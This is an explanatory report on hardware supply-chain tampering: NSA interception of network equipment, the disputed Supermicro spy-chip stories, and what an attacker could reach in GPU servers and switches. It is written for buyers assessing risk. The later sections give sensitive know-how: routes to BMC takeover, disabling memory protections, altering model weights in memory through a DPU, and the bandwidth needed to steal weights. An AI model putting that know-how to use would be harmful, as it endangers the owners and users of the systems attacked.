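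Interdiction was probably a small part of the NSA's work. According to a 2007 presentation cited by The Intercept, the agency used supply-chain operations to reach "isolated or complex networks". This suggests that most buyers of network equipment are unlikely targets. A company with valuable AI models on a closed cluster has more reason to worry, because such a network is hard to reach from outside.

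The receiving country probably bugged the typewriters, whereas the Syrian government had no part in the router operation, whose victim was a Syrian company. Greenwald wrote that the NSA intercepted devices "being exported from the US", which would mean the exporting country did the tampering. However, the newsletter article doesn't give a location, and the published text on the Syrian operation doesn't name the manufacturer, so it isn't certain that those devices passed through the United States.

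The order from China shows that the NSA could also work abroad. The Intercept's *Core Secrets* (2014) reported on TAREX, an NSA field program whose tasks included enabling supply-chain operations and hardware implants. A 2012 guide listed TAREX staff in Beijing, South Korea and Germany, which all have large telecommunications manufacturers in or near them, but it didn't describe the staff's work there. A buyer should therefore consider the states where a shipment starts and is transferred between planes, as well as the host state.

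The carriers' role is also unclear. UPS, which had shipped Cisco's hardware since 1997, said it required a court order or similar legal process before responding to outside requests, and knew of no such orders from the NSA. Techdirt's *UPS Insists That It Is Not Helping The NSA 'Interdict' Packages* (2014) reports this statement and adds that the US Postal Service denied taking part and that FedEx and DHL didn't answer a reporter's questions. Even if the denials are true, they don't rule out interception at a customs facility, or with an employee's help that the company's spokesperson didn't know about. The newsletter article credits "Intelligence Community partners", meaning other US agencies, and doesn't mention carriers.

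There is no good evidence that the manufacturers knew. Appelbaum and colleagues found nothing in the documents to suggest that the companies in the catalogue had helped the NSA or knew about the implants. Cisco, Western Digital, Juniper and Huawei all denied knowledge or involvement. The NSA didn't need the manufacturers' consent, since it could open the boxes in transit. The Intercept reported that in other programs the agency worked with some US firms to weaken encryption products and with some foreign firms to make their devices easier to spy on, but it didn't name the firms.

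Whether the practice continues can only be inferred. The latest interdiction in these documents appears on the 2013 slide. TAO still exists as Computer Network Operations, and the NSA hasn't said in any of its published replies that it stopped the practice. The NSA considered these operations among its most productive, so it would have had little reason to give them up, apart from the embarrassment of 2014. A buyer could reasonably assume that the NSA can still do this, without assuming that it does so often.

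### Cisco's protest and the official replies

Cisco objected within days of the book's release. Mark Chandler, its general counsel, wrote that the company didn't work with any government to weaken its products and that it should be able to count on the government not to interfere with lawful deliveries. The Desk noted that he did not say Cisco had been unaware of the interceptions.

On 15 May 2014 Chambers wrote to President Obama that the allegations, if true, would undermine confidence in the industry and in technology companies' ability to deliver products around the world. "We simply cannot operate this way," he wrote. Scuiletti (2014) reports in *Cisco CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance* that he asked for new "rules of the road" that would serve national security while meeting the needs of global commerce. According to Hesseldahl, Chambers also warned that the internet could fragment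 if trust was not repaired.

Chambers went further at a press session five days later. He wanted countries to agree that "we won't mess with the supply chain", Network Computing reported. This would have been a much larger commitment than a limit on the NSA, and hard to enforce because interdictions are rarely caught. Cisco had a commercial reason to complain, since foreign customers might turn to other suppliers. Schneier noted that Cisco later offered to ship equipment to decoy addresses.

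The NSA neither confirmed nor denied the interceptions. In two statements in May 2014, which Splinter's *The NSA Might Have Placed a Bug in Your Router* reproduces, it declined to discuss specific activities but said that it acted only against "valid foreign intelligence targets" and took care not to affect innocent users of the same technology. The claim about targets is consistent with everything in the newsletter article, because a Syrian state telephone company could well be a valid target under US rules. The claim about innocent users is harder to reconcile with the Syrian operation, which gave the NSA billing records from a national mobile network.

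That October the NSA told The Intercept that it "should come as no surprise" that it conducted targeted operations. It also cited a presidential directive that requires signals intelligence to take account of global trade and an open, secure internet. Obama had issued that directive in January 2014, four months before Chambers sent him Cisco's complaint.

### Other states

The Soviet typewriter operation is the closest documented parallel. There is less evidence for other countries, and most of it comes from US intelligence documents that The Intercept reviewed.

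According to a source with only indirect access, the French foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, began delivering computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services in 2002, and by 2004 it could read everything those machines processed. If this is accurate, France was the supplier and had no need to intercept a shipment. According to US documents, Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had set up front companies by 2005 to gain access to computer components in the supply chain. The documents didn't identify the BND's targets or say what the companies did. Both cases concern tampering with the supply chain, but neither is a documented interdiction.

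In a 2009 assessment, US agencies judged that Russia was able to conduct supply-chain operations and that China was "probably" conducting them. The passages that The Intercept published include no specific case of an intercepted shipment, and the judgments are those of a rival government.

The public evidence doesn't show that the United States intercepts hardware more than other countries do. Its operations are better known because Snowden leaked its files, and nobody has leaked a comparable collection from Russia or China. According to the 2009 assessment, victims were unwilling to report incidents, and US agencies lacked the access and technology to detect supply-chain operations reliably.

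## The Supermicro reports and how to judge them

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to server boards sold by Supermicro, a hardware company in San Jose, California. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report, and Bloomberg stood by it.

Bloomberg alleged that the chips were added at the factory, before the servers shipped, so proof of its story would not be evidence of greater risk in a customs warehouse. The case is still useful to someone importing servers because the alleged implant worked through the BMC, which an attacker could also reach in transit. The dispute also shows how to judge a claim of tampering when nobody produces the altered machine.

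### What Bloomberg claimed in 2018

The report appeared on 4 October 2018 and relied on 17 anonymous sources from companies and government, according to CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story*. Its main claims were:

- Operatives from a unit of China's People's Liberation Army added the chips at the factories of Supermicro's subcontractors. HSToday quotes the passage, which attributes the insertion "during the manufacturing process" to two officials.
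- The boards reached almost 30 companies, a figure that Krebs on Security (2018) repeated the next day while noting that nobody had corroborated the story. Gizmodo Australia adds government agencies to the list of users.
- Amazon learned of the chips in 2015 while it was buying Elemental, a video technology company that used Supermicro servers. As Computer Weekly summarizes the claim, Amazon then audited its other Supermicro servers and found similar chips in a data center in Beijing.
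- Apple found malicious chips in its own servers in 2015 and reported them to the FBI.

Bloomberg compared the chip to a grain of rice and said it gave the spies a hidden way into any network that contained an altered server. Bloomberg published few technical details. Engineers inferred from its illustrations that the chip would change the BMC's firmware as it loaded, but the illustrations may have been an artist's guess.

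A second Bloomberg report soon afterward, this time with a named source, alleged an implant inside a server's network connector. In *Much Ado About Hardware Implants*, Wood (2018), who works on hardware security at the consultancy NCC Group, found nothing in the report that an outsider could verify, and thought someone had most likely mistaken the ordinary signal-conditioning parts of a fast network connector for an implant.

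### The denials

Apple (2018) denied the story in detail, whereas companies often decline to comment on stories about national security. It said that it had "never found malicious chips" or deliberately planted vulnerabilities in any server, had never contacted the FBI about such an incident, knew of no FBI investigation, and was not under a gag order. It also disputed details, saying for example that its subsidiary Topsy had used about 2,000 Supermicro servers, not 7,000. Apple's best guess was that Bloomberg had confused the story with a 2016 incident in which Apple found an infected driver on one Supermicro server in a lab and concluded that the infection was accidental.

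Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, later said that the company had searched its emails and its data center, financial and shipment records. Data Center Knowledge's *Apple, AWS CEOs Say Bloomberg Should Retract the Spy Chip Story* quotes him as saying the chance that it had happened without his knowledge was "virtually zero". Apple's security chief told Congress in a letter that the company had found no sign of the outbound traffic such an implant would produce.

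Amazon's cloud division, AWS, responded in *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek's Erroneous Article*. AWS said it had commissioned one outside security assessment of Elemental before the purchase, and that the assessors reported no altered chips or hardware. It also denied finding any in its data centers or taking part in a government investigation. Bloomberg had suggested that Amazon sold its Beijing equipment to get rid of compromised servers. AWS replied that its Chinese partner had owned the data centers from the start, and that new Chinese rules required AWS to transfer the hardware.

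Supermicro told Reuters that it had never sold servers with malicious chips or found any in its products, and that no customer or government agency had ever told it otherwise (Fortune, *Apple Demands Bloomberg Retract Chinese Hardware Hacking Story*, 2018). This denial carries the least weight because Bloomberg did not accuse Supermicro of knowing about the chips.

The Register's *Decoding the Chinese Super Micro super spy-chip super-scandal* (2018) looked for loopholes in the denials and found only small ones. One of Amazon's sentences covered only what AWS knew "when acquiring Elemental", and another said "we" had found nothing, which might exclude an outside auditor. Apple's main denial had no such gap. The Register also thought it very unlikely that public companies would lie outright, given how markets and regulators would react.

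The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both said they had "no reason to doubt" the companies. Their statements support the denials, but they don't mean that either agency had examined any servers. According to Bloomberg's *U.S. Agency Backs Tech Firms Denying China Hacked Their Systems*, national security officials said the FBI had looked into the matter in a counterintelligence investigation. If so, DHS may not have known what the FBI knew.

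Senior US officials later made stronger statements. Kirstjen Nielsen, who then ran DHS, said the department had no evidence supporting the article. Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, said "we've seen no evidence" of manipulated Supermicro products. FBI Director Christopher Wray warned people to be careful what they read, without denying the article.

In December 2018 Supermicro announced the results of an outside audit. *Super Micro Says Audit Found No Malicious Motherboard Components, Countering Report* (Fleishman, 2018) reports that an investigations firm had examined a variety of boards and found nothing malicious. Supermicro chose the firm and had a great deal at stake in the result.

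Even an honest audit could have missed a targeted attack. If a fraction *p* of all boards contained an implant, the chance that *n* randomly chosen boards would all be clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An auditor who examined 100 boards would find no implants less than 1% of the time if one board in 20 had one, but about 90% of the time if one in 1,000 did. The audit is therefore good evidence against widespread tampering but weak evidence against a few altered boards sent to chosen customers.

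### A named source's doubts

Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security trainer, was one of the few people Bloomberg named. He had given the reporters background on how implants work but knew nothing about the alleged case. A few days after publication, he said on the Risky Business podcast that the article made him uneasy. The blogger John Gruber (2018) transcribed part of the interview, in which FitzPatrick said he had described to one of the reporters how an implant might work in theory, and then read in the article that anonymous sources had confirmed all of it. "Either I have excellent foresight or something else is going on," he said.

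According to VICE's *The China stealth hacking report just took a major hit*, he also called the plan itself neither scalable nor logical, because an attacker has easier options in hardware, firmware and software. He pointed out that he earns money when people worry about hardware attacks, so his doubts ran against his own interest.

One explanation for the overlap is that the reporters put FitzPatrick's hypothetical to their sources, who agreed that it sounded right. Another is that there may be only a few sensible ways to attack a server through its BMC. In Securing Hardware's *Hardware Implants*, FitzPatrick reproduces advice that he says he wrote in September 2017 after looking at a photograph of a server board. Altering the BMC's firmware came first on his list and adding a device to the board came third. He notes that Trammell Hudson reached a very similar assessment a year later after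 looking at Bloomberg's illustration. The overlap is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than it first seems. But an outside expert could have supplied the technical details, so they don't show that any source had seen a chip.

FitzPatrick says in the same article that he is confident the story contains some truth, and that details probably got lost as people without hardware training passed them on.

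The podcast's own attempt to confirm the story failed. A source its host, Patrick Gray, had used for 15 years showed him photographs of an unlabelled chip, supposedly from a teardown of a Supermicro board. The source later admitted that the photographs were of different equipment and that the teardown had found no hardware back door. Gray and Boileau published the correction in *A podcast on Bloomberg's absolutely wild Supermicro story*.

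### The 2021 follow-up

Bloomberg returned to the subject on 12 February 2021 with a longer report that said the original had captured only part of a larger chain of events. The reporters had apparently spoken to more than fifty people, as the technology blog Pixel Envy (2021) noted. The opening, which Pixel Envy's *Supermicro Redux* quotes, described three incidents:

| Year | Who was involved | What Bloomberg alleged | Kind of tampering |
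|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | US Department of Defense | Thousands of its servers sent military network data to China | Code hidden in the chips that start the machine |
| 2014 | Intel | A Chinese group entered its network through one server | Malware from a supplier's update site |
| 2015 | FBI | It warned several companies about one manufacturer's servers | An extra chip containing malicious code |

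Bloomberg linked all three to China and Supermicro. It said US intelligence had kept the discoveries largely secret while it tried to counter each attack and learn what China could do. Vumetric's *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* (2021) reports that fourteen former law enforcement and intelligence officials said Supermicro's products had been under federal scrutiny for much of the previous decade. Mike Quinn, a former senior executive at Cisco and Microsoft, was among those who spoke on the record about added chips. He said US Air Force officials had briefed him about them. A second news digest, Vumetric's *Supermicro spy chips, the sequel* (2021), adds that US investigators had begun working with people in the private sector to analyze the chips.

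This case was stronger than the one in 2018. Two of the three incidents involved altered firmware or updates, which are cheaper than an added chip and closer to what FitzPatrick said a sensible attacker would do. The long secret investigation would explain why so few officials could discuss it. Earlier reporting also gave some support to one part. The Register reported in 2018 that Apple's infected driver came from Supermicro's own customer download site, and that Chinese hackers had allegedly infected it in 2015. Apple regarded its case as an accident, but the episode suggests somebody had tampered with Supermicro's downloads.

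The new report still didn't prove the old one. Only the 2015 incident involved an extra chip, and the Intel breach required no physical access. The number of people interviewed is also a poor measure of evidence, because fifty people can each know a small piece or repeat the same rumor. Quinn said that officials had told him about the chips, which is hearsay even if he remembered the briefing perfectly. A federal investigation shows only that investigators had suspicions.

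Supermicro (2021) called the report "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations". It also quoted the NSA, which said it stood by its 2018 comments and could not confirm that the newly alleged incident "ever occurred". That wording is weaker than a denial, but an agency that knew the claim was true and wanted to keep it secret could have declined to comment.

Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, noticed that the new report mentioned Apple and Amazon only to say that they had asked for retractions. Bloomberg never withdrew its claims about the two companies, but it added no evidence for them. Hackett thought the best critique came from Matt Tait, a security researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, who objected to the "third- and fourth-hand sourcing" of such a serious claim. Tait said that if Bloomberg had documents, it should publish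 them.

### Could such an implant work?

An added chip could probably do a modest version of what Bloomberg described. Nicholas Weaver of the International Computer Science Institute called the attack plausible because the BMC loads some of its data from a separate memory chip that an implant could imitate. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*, Cambridge hardware researcher A. Theodore Markettos examined the firmware Supermicro offered for a board like the one in Bloomberg's illustration. He found a workable scenario in which a small change made the BMC fetch more code over the network. He also wrote that the case contained "few facts, and much supposition".

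Two researchers then built demonstrations. In December 2018, Hudson presented a proof-of-concept implant in *Modchips of the State*. Its capabilities were similar to those described in the Bloomberg report, though he said he didn't know how much of that report was true. His chip was slightly larger than the part it replaced, and he connected it with external wires. According to TechSpot's *Hobbyists can plant hidden spy chips on motherboards for $200*, he thought anyone able to manufacture chips could do a neater job.

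In 2019 Monta Elkins of the security firm Foxguard took control of a Cisco firewall using a chip from a $2 hobbyist board. The $200 in TechSpot's headline is far below Huang's estimate of tens of thousands of dollars for a crude implant, but a demonstration doesn't have to survive inspection or work reliably for years. Boing Boing (2019) points out that neither researcher argued such attacks were likely to be common, and that both said software attacks can often give a hacker just as much access.

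The more ambitious version is harder to believe. Bloomberg said the chip had its own memory, networking and processing power. ServeTheHome, a site that reviews servers, objected that this sounded like a whole BMC, whose separate parts are each many times larger than the alleged implant. FitzPatrick agreed that a complete computer the size of a pencil point was far-fetched, but thought a chip that size could subvert the larger computer around it.

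An attacker might add a chip, even though altering firmware is cheaper, because the chip could survive a firmware update. Markettos gave this reason in reply to a reader, noting that buyers often update firmware, which would erase a malicious version. Wood adds that an auditor who compares the flash chip's contents with a known-good copy would find altered firmware, but might find nothing wrong if a separate chip changed the data on its way to the BMC. Signature checks would stop many such implants, but Wood says that some checks have a flaw that lets an implant bypass them, and that NCC Group has built tools to exploit it.

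An implant that contacts its operator also has to get past the buyer's network monitoring. Wood thought the large companies Bloomberg named would catch unexplained traffic immediately, unless the implant stayed silent until someone activated it. Hudson was less confident and said there were ways to reach a BMC without producing traffic that a defender would readily identify. A company that keeps its BMCs on an isolated network is better protected, but Markettos warned that on some boards a BMC might still send data through the server's main network card.

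A factory attack is also hard to limit to chosen targets. Altering a common board design may put implants in millions of machines, most of them of no interest to the attacker, and FitzPatrick had no answer for how the implants would escape notice if they all contacted the same server. Interdiction avoids this problem because the attacker opens only the chosen buyer's crates, but the attacker then has to work on a finished board. Wood expects a chip added at that stage to need wires that a trained eye could see, whereas a change to the board's design before manufacture would be almost undetectable to anyone without the original design files. A buyer therefore has a better chance of finding a chip added in transit than one inserted through the factory attack that Bloomberg described.

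### Did this one exist?

On the evidence published by early 2021, the 2018 story was probably wrong about Apple and Amazon. Both companies denied it in terms that would be hard to explain if the story were true, and Bloomberg's later report contained nothing new about them.

The most serious problem with the reports is the lack of a specimen. The day after the first report appeared, Michael Riley, who co-wrote it, wrote that "there is physical evidence out there in the world" and that it would be hard to keep more from emerging. Gruber (2021) quoted him more than two years later and used the same reasoning against the story, arguing that more evidence would have emerged if it were true. Hackett also asked why none of the alleged chips had turned up in public.

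Gruber's argument is strong but not conclusive. Most owners never look closely at the chips on their boards, and a company that found an implant might hand it to the FBI and keep quiet. FitzPatrick also points out that someone could hide an implant inside the package of an ordinary component, where it would be much harder to notice. But Bloomberg alleged that almost 30 companies had received the boards, and researchers and owners had reason to look once its story ran. The more boards there were, the harder it is to believe that nobody outside government found one.

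Narrower versions of the story are more plausible. US investigators may well have suspected Supermicro products for years, and they may have found altered firmware or a tampered update. Bloomberg's sources could then have combined several real incidents into one story about a chip. Wood mentions similar speculation, involving bad firmware updates and common BMC bugs. None of this establishes that an added chip existed. The 2026 smuggling indictment of people linked to Supermicro has no bearing on the question.

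### How to judge the next claim

A buyer who hears that someone has tampered with a particular model of server can ask for six things:

1. **A physical specimen.** Does anyone have an altered board, and can outsiders examine it? A photograph isn't enough, as Gray discovered.
2. **An independent teardown.** Someone with no stake in the result should compare the board with a reference unit and the manufacturer's design files. An unfamiliar chip may be innocent. FitzPatrick says that manufacturers often put two pieces of silicon in one package, and that some odd-looking modifications exist to prevent counterfeiting, or to get around such protection.
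3. **A chain of custody.** Who held the board between the factory and the laboratory? Without this record, even a real implant doesn't show where someone inserted it.
4. **Captured traffic.** A recording of the implant contacting its operator would be strong evidence. Silence proves little, since the beacon in the Syrian network equipment took months to call.
5. **Named witnesses.** Did they see the implant themselves, or did somebody brief them about it?
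6. **People who could legally speak.** Officials with security clearances may have to stay silent, and a court may forbid a company to talk. A company that declines to comment has told the buyer almost nothing, whereas one that issues a detailed denial and says it is under no gag order has taken a legal and commercial risk.

The table applies these tests to the Supermicro chips and to Project GUNMAN, the case with specimens.

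| Test | Supermicro, as of early 2021 | GUNMAN |
|---|---|---|
| Specimen | None in public | Sixteen typewriters |
| Independent teardown | None of an altered board; the audit that Supermicro commissioned found only clean ones | Detailed, but by the NSA, which was not a neutral party |
| Chain of custody | Nothing to trace without a specimen | Clear once the NSA took the machines; poor before that, because the embassy's records were gone |
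| Captured traffic | Alleged for 2010 but not published; Apple said it found none | Embassy inspectors had caught none before the discovery |
| Named witnesses | They include Quinn, who relied on a briefing, and FitzPatrick, who knew nothing of the case | Arneson, who found the first implant, and Bainbridge, who took part in the 1978 inspection |
| Who could speak | Apple said it was free to; officials in a secret investigation probably were not | Only anonymous officials in the 1987 press reports; the NSA later released its history |

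Some tests deserve more weight than others. GUNMAN is convincing without captured traffic because engineers could take the implants apart. Its poor custody records only make it harder to establish where the KGB installed them. Documents can partly make up for a missing specimen, as they do for the NSA's interception of routers. This is why Tait asked Bloomberg to publish any documents it had.

A true claim can also fail most of these tests for years. In 1987, newspaper readers had only the word of anonymous officials as evidence for GUNMAN. The US government had found those implants in its own buildings and could keep all of them. It did not control the servers of the almost 30 companies in the Supermicro reports, and any one of those companies could have settled the matter by giving an altered board to an independent laboratory.

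## What tampering could reach in a GPU server or network switch

Bloomberg alleged that an implanted chip attacked servers through the baseboard management controller (BMC). Whether or not the story is true, the BMC is a sensible target because someone who controls it can control most of the machine. Other parts would give an intruder less control. The table lists the parts that matter to someone assessing a delivery.

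| Part | What a tampered one could read or control | What would remove altered firmware |
|---|---|---|
| BMC and its flash chip | Power, startup, keyboard and screen, firmware updates; on some models the server's memory | Rewriting the flash chip from outside, or replacing it |
| DPU | The server's network traffic; its memory, unless protections block access | Rewriting the DPU's own firmware and operating system, or replacing the card |
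| Ordinary network card | The same traffic and memory, with less room for extra software | Rewriting its firmware, or replacing the card |
| GPU or other plug-in card | The data it processes; the server's memory, unless protections block access | Rewriting its firmware, or replacing the card |
| Internal management bus | Messages between the BMC and other parts | Nothing to rewrite, because the bus is only wiring; the owner has to find the tampered part on it |
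| Power supply | The server's power; messages to the BMC | Replacing the unit |
| Switch control board | Where traffic goes, and who receives copies of it | Reinstalling the switch's operating system, for changes there; rewriting or replacing flash chips, for changes beneath it |
| Optical module | In principle, the traffic on one link | Replacing the module |

Replacing a server's disks or reinstalling its operating system would not remove any of these changes, because each part keeps its firmware on its own chips. Rewriting the firmware would also leave any added chip in place. Researchers have demonstrated attacks through BMCs, DPUs and GPUs. The entries for power supplies and optical modules are based more on what their design would allow than on demonstrated attacks.

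### Why the BMC is the prize

The baseboard management controller (BMC) starts before the server and keeps running after the server shuts down. Moore stressed in his August 2026 research that only cutting the mains power stops it. Security software on the server can't monitor the BMC, because it has its own operating system and user accounts. An administrator who logs in to the BMC can use the server's keyboard and screen, turn the power on or off, choose what the server starts from, and update firmware. A tampered BMC could do the same before the buyer had installed anything.

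Some BMCs can also access the server's memory. HPE's iLO 4 controller has a 16-megabyte window into that memory, and the operating system can't detect its use. In 2019 researchers used an iLO 4 to read NotPetya's encryption keys from a server that the destructive malware had locked. Other researchers showed similar access on Dell's controller that year.

These results don't apply directly to a new GPU server, since the iLO 4 is an old design. Moore describes a harder route on Supermicro boards. The intruder has to clear protective settings in the BMC and then restart the server, and the server's own settings may still block access. He divides a full remote takeover into five steps, from an anonymous connection to control of the server. He rates the last two as the hardest, which are altering the BMC's firmware and getting from the BMC to the server. Someone who has the machine open in front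 of them could skip the first four steps by writing directly to the flash chip, unless the BMC checks its firmware's signature.

An intruder may be able to tamper with a server through its baseboard management controller (BMC), without access to the memory. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's attack team found 18 vulnerabilities in a widely used BMC firmware and wrote nine working exploits. From the BMC, the team changed the server's startup options and got a command prompt without a password. It also wrote to the chip that holds the server's main firmware, and so could turn off Secure Boot, the check that only signed software may start. American Megatrends, which makes the BMC firmware, developed patches. A buyer still can't rely on the server's startup checks alone, because a compromised BMC may be able to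 disable them.

The BMC accepts any part on the management bus without credentials. It also requests a description from each part, and the reply includes the lengths and counts that the BMC uses to read it. Moore found BMC software that didn't check these numbers properly, so a false length could make the software write past the end of its own memory.

An interceptor could therefore attack the BMC through a doctored network card or power supply without touching the BMC's own chips. Power supplies usually slide out of the back of a server with the case closed, so a seal across the lid doesn't protect them. Moore gives more ordinary examples of suspect parts: a counterfeit, a second-hand riser (a small board that holds plug-in cards), or a network card with flawed firmware.

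Commands can also travel from the BMC to other parts of the server. On 17 of the 19 vendors' systems in Moore's inventory, the BMC accepted commands for reaching small chips on other parts, including memory modules, power supplies and plug-in cards. An owner who replaces only a compromised BMC's flash chip can't assume that the other parts are clean.

The server can often control the BMC as well. Some controllers trust any command from inside the machine, so an administrator on the server may be able to add BMC accounts or rewrite the BMC's firmware without a BMC password. *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp*, a preview of Moore's talks from runZero, the security company he co-founded, points out that separating the management network doesn't block this route, because the server and BMC are connected inside the case. A delivery contractor who starts the server for a test could therefore alter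 the BMC with only an administrator's login.

According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025), an owner would find it very hard to disinfect a modified BMC and confirm that it was clean without physically replacing the flash chip. Some malicious firmware has faked its own update.

### Network cards, DPUs and GPUs

A network card handles everything the server sends or receives, and it can read that traffic unless the server's processor encrypts it first. Data processing units (DPUs) often take over the encryption to save the processor work, so a compromised DPU may see the data before encryption and hold the keys.

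A DPU also has plenty of processing power and memory for an intruder's software. Nvidia's BlueField-3 has its own Arm processor cores and 32 gigabytes of memory, according to *Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs* (2026). Remote DMA lets it reach the memory of other machines across the network. AI clusters need this fast access to keep their GPUs supplied with data.

NVIDIA presents the DPU's separation from the server as a security feature. Monitoring software on the DPU keeps working even if an intruder takes over the server, and the intruder can't tamper with it from the server. But the same separation would make it hard for software on the server to inspect a compromised DPU.

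The main protection against a hostile GPU or other plug-in card is the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which restricts DMA. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack that took control of a GPU by repeatedly disturbing its memory cells until stored bits flipped. Without an IOMMU, the GPU could reach all of the main processor's memory. With one, it could reach only the areas set aside for its driver, the software that operates the card. The attack still took over the operating system by corrupting data in those areas and exploiting bugs in the driver. An IOMMU therefore makes an attack harder, but a hostile card may still succeed if its driver has flaws.

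Buyers can't assume that this protection is on. An article about related attacks on two Nvidia cards, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), says that the default firmware settings leave the IOMMU off. Someone who intercepted a server could also turn it off without leaving a physical trace, but a buyer who checks the settings on arrival can turn it back on in minutes.

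Some processors offer stronger protection. AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts the memory of each virtual machine, and the hardware stops devices from reaching its private memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that newer versions make an exception for devices that prove their identity and firmware to the virtual machine. An approved card can then read private memory directly, so the protection depends on how reliable that proof is.

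### Altering a model through the DPU

In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium demonstrated that someone who controls a DPU could change an AI model's answers. The attack altered the model's weights in the memory of an Nvidia platform while the model was running, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. One altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Another told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to the hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user had no sign of it.

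The attacker generally had to be on a network with access to the DPU or the BMC, and certain security settings had to be off. CNN doesn't name the settings, but Nvidia replied that strong memory access protections can block the attack, which suggests that the settings include the IOMMU or something similar. Nvidia also said that it "did not identify anything the industry wasn't previously aware of". Eclypsium answered that such protections depend on how owners configure and use them.

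CNN asked two outside experts to review the findings. FitzPatrick, the hardware trainer who had doubted Bloomberg's chip story, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other DMA attacks and he saw no reason to doubt the results. Dominic Rizzo of the Institute for Security and Technology described the attacks as "a pretty general attack path on modern infrastructure" and said solutions had to start much deeper in the system.

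FitzPatrick and Nvidia agree that the technique isn't new, and neither disputes that it works when the protections are off. Eclypsium sells firmware and hardware security products, so it has an interest in the publicity. FitzPatrick's support counts for more because he has been publicly skeptical of hardware scares.

The demonstration was remote, so it is not evidence of how often anyone tampers with DPUs in transit. However, an interceptor who opened the server before delivery could meet both conditions by altering the DPU's software and turning off the memory protections. The owner might then find nothing wrong with the model's files, because this kind of attack changes only the copy in memory. Restarting the model would load the correct weights, but a compromised DPU could change them again.

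Eclypsium had already shown that an intruder could compromise the same family of cards. In a conference talk, *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, Lyakhov and Michael presented a way around Secure Boot on the BlueField-3. They used it to build what they call the first known DPU bootkit, malicious code that loads before the operating system, and then attacked the server's memory from the DPU.

That result raises doubts about the protection Nvidia describes in its BlueField documentation, a chain in which each piece of software checks the next. The chain starts from code in the chip and a fingerprint of the signing key in one-time fuses, and Nvidia writes that there should be no way to bypass it at that root while the card is running. The fuses may well have worked as designed while a later check failed. Nvidia may since have fixed the flaw the researchers used, so the talk gives a buyer reason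 to check the DPU's firmware version but does not prove that a current card is vulnerable to the attack.

### Switches and optical modules

The processor on a switch's control board sets where the switching chip sends traffic. Someone who controlled that processor could copy selected traffic to another port, redirect traffic or cut a machine off. Most traffic never passes through the control processor, which is too slow to handle it, so an intruder would probably have to copy selectively or send the copies elsewhere.

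A switch serves many machines, so one tampered unit could affect a whole row of racks, much as the NSA reached a mobile phone network through Syria's internet backbone. But a switch normally can't read the memory of the servers connected to it, as a tampered card inside a server could, and it can't read traffic that the servers encrypt. AI clusters often leave traffic between their GPUs unencrypted for speed, so that traffic would be the most exposed.

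Reinstalling a switch's operating system removes changes to that system but leaves the startup firmware and the BMC as they were.

An optical module is a small device with limited power. It normally contains a memory chip that identifies it to the switch and electronics that convert the signal. A doctored module could in principle copy or disrupt the traffic on its own link, but finding something useful in hundreds of gigabits a second would take more computing power than a module normally has. Modules are easy to replace, so a buyer who distrusts a batch can buy others from a different source.

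### How much data has to leave

Copying a large model takes a lot of data. If a file contains $S$ bytes and the connection carries $r$ bits per second, the transfer takes

$$t = \frac{8S}{r}$$

seconds. The table compares one terabyte of weights with the instructions for changing a million of them. The instructions come to about 6 megabytes, assuming five bytes to give each weight's position and one byte for its new value.

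| Connection speed | Copy 1 terabyte of weights | Send changes to a million weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kbit/s | 25 years | 80 minutes |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 48 seconds |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 0.5 seconds |
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 5 milliseconds |

Even at 10 kbit/s, an intruder could send out a 256-bit encryption key in less than 0.03 seconds and hide it in traffic the owner expects to see.

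Copying the weights is easier to notice, but a thief could do it slowly. Sending a terabyte over a year takes about 250 kbit/s, less than a low-quality video call uses. A hundred implants that each sent a different hundredth of the file at 1 Mbit/s would finish in 22 hours, the same time as one implant at 100 Mbit/s. Storing the weights at half the precision would halve every figure in the middle column. An operator therefore needs to monitor the total data leaving the cluster over months, as well as the speed of each connection.

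An attacker who steals an encryption key still has to get the encrypted model data, for example by recording traffic outside the building or stealing a disk. A stolen BMC password is more immediately useful to someone who can reach the management network, because it gives them control of the server.

Interceptors who knew which model the buyer would run could alter it without any of the traffic listed in the table, by loading the changes into the implant beforehand. That would be hard if the buyer updated the model every few weeks, since changes prepared for one version probably wouldn't work on the next.

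### Implants compared with remote exploits

An intelligence service could attack most of these parts over a network instead, and Moore's research suggests that this has become cheap. He and his collaborators used language models to search BMC firmware and confirmed 123 vulnerabilities. The models processed 38 billion tokens (fragments of text) over one month, and used only 6% of them to develop exploits. Most of the flaws required a valid login, but four attack chains on three vendors' systems did not.

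These findings raised the share of devices that an attacker could take over without a password from 8% to 29%, in a sample of about 130,000 management devices on company networks, almost all of them BMCs. In *Out of band, out of mind*, a report on Moore's DEF CON talk, Kerner gives a rise from roughly 12% to one in three, and says that some of the devices Moore found controlled a million dollars of GPU hardware behind a web login with no password. Moore's company sells tools for finding exposed devices, and the sample covers ordinary company networks, so the rate in a well-run AI data center could be much lower.

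Weak factory passwords make some attacks easier. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) describes a scan that found 36,872 BMCs on the public internet. About two thirds would send a scrambled form of a password to anyone who asked, and an attacker could use it to guess the password offline. Supermicro's newer factory passwords consist of ten capital letters, and eight GPUs could try all 26¹⁰ (about 141 trillion) possibilities in about an hour. The researchers recovered two such passwords from a US company that rents out GPU servers.

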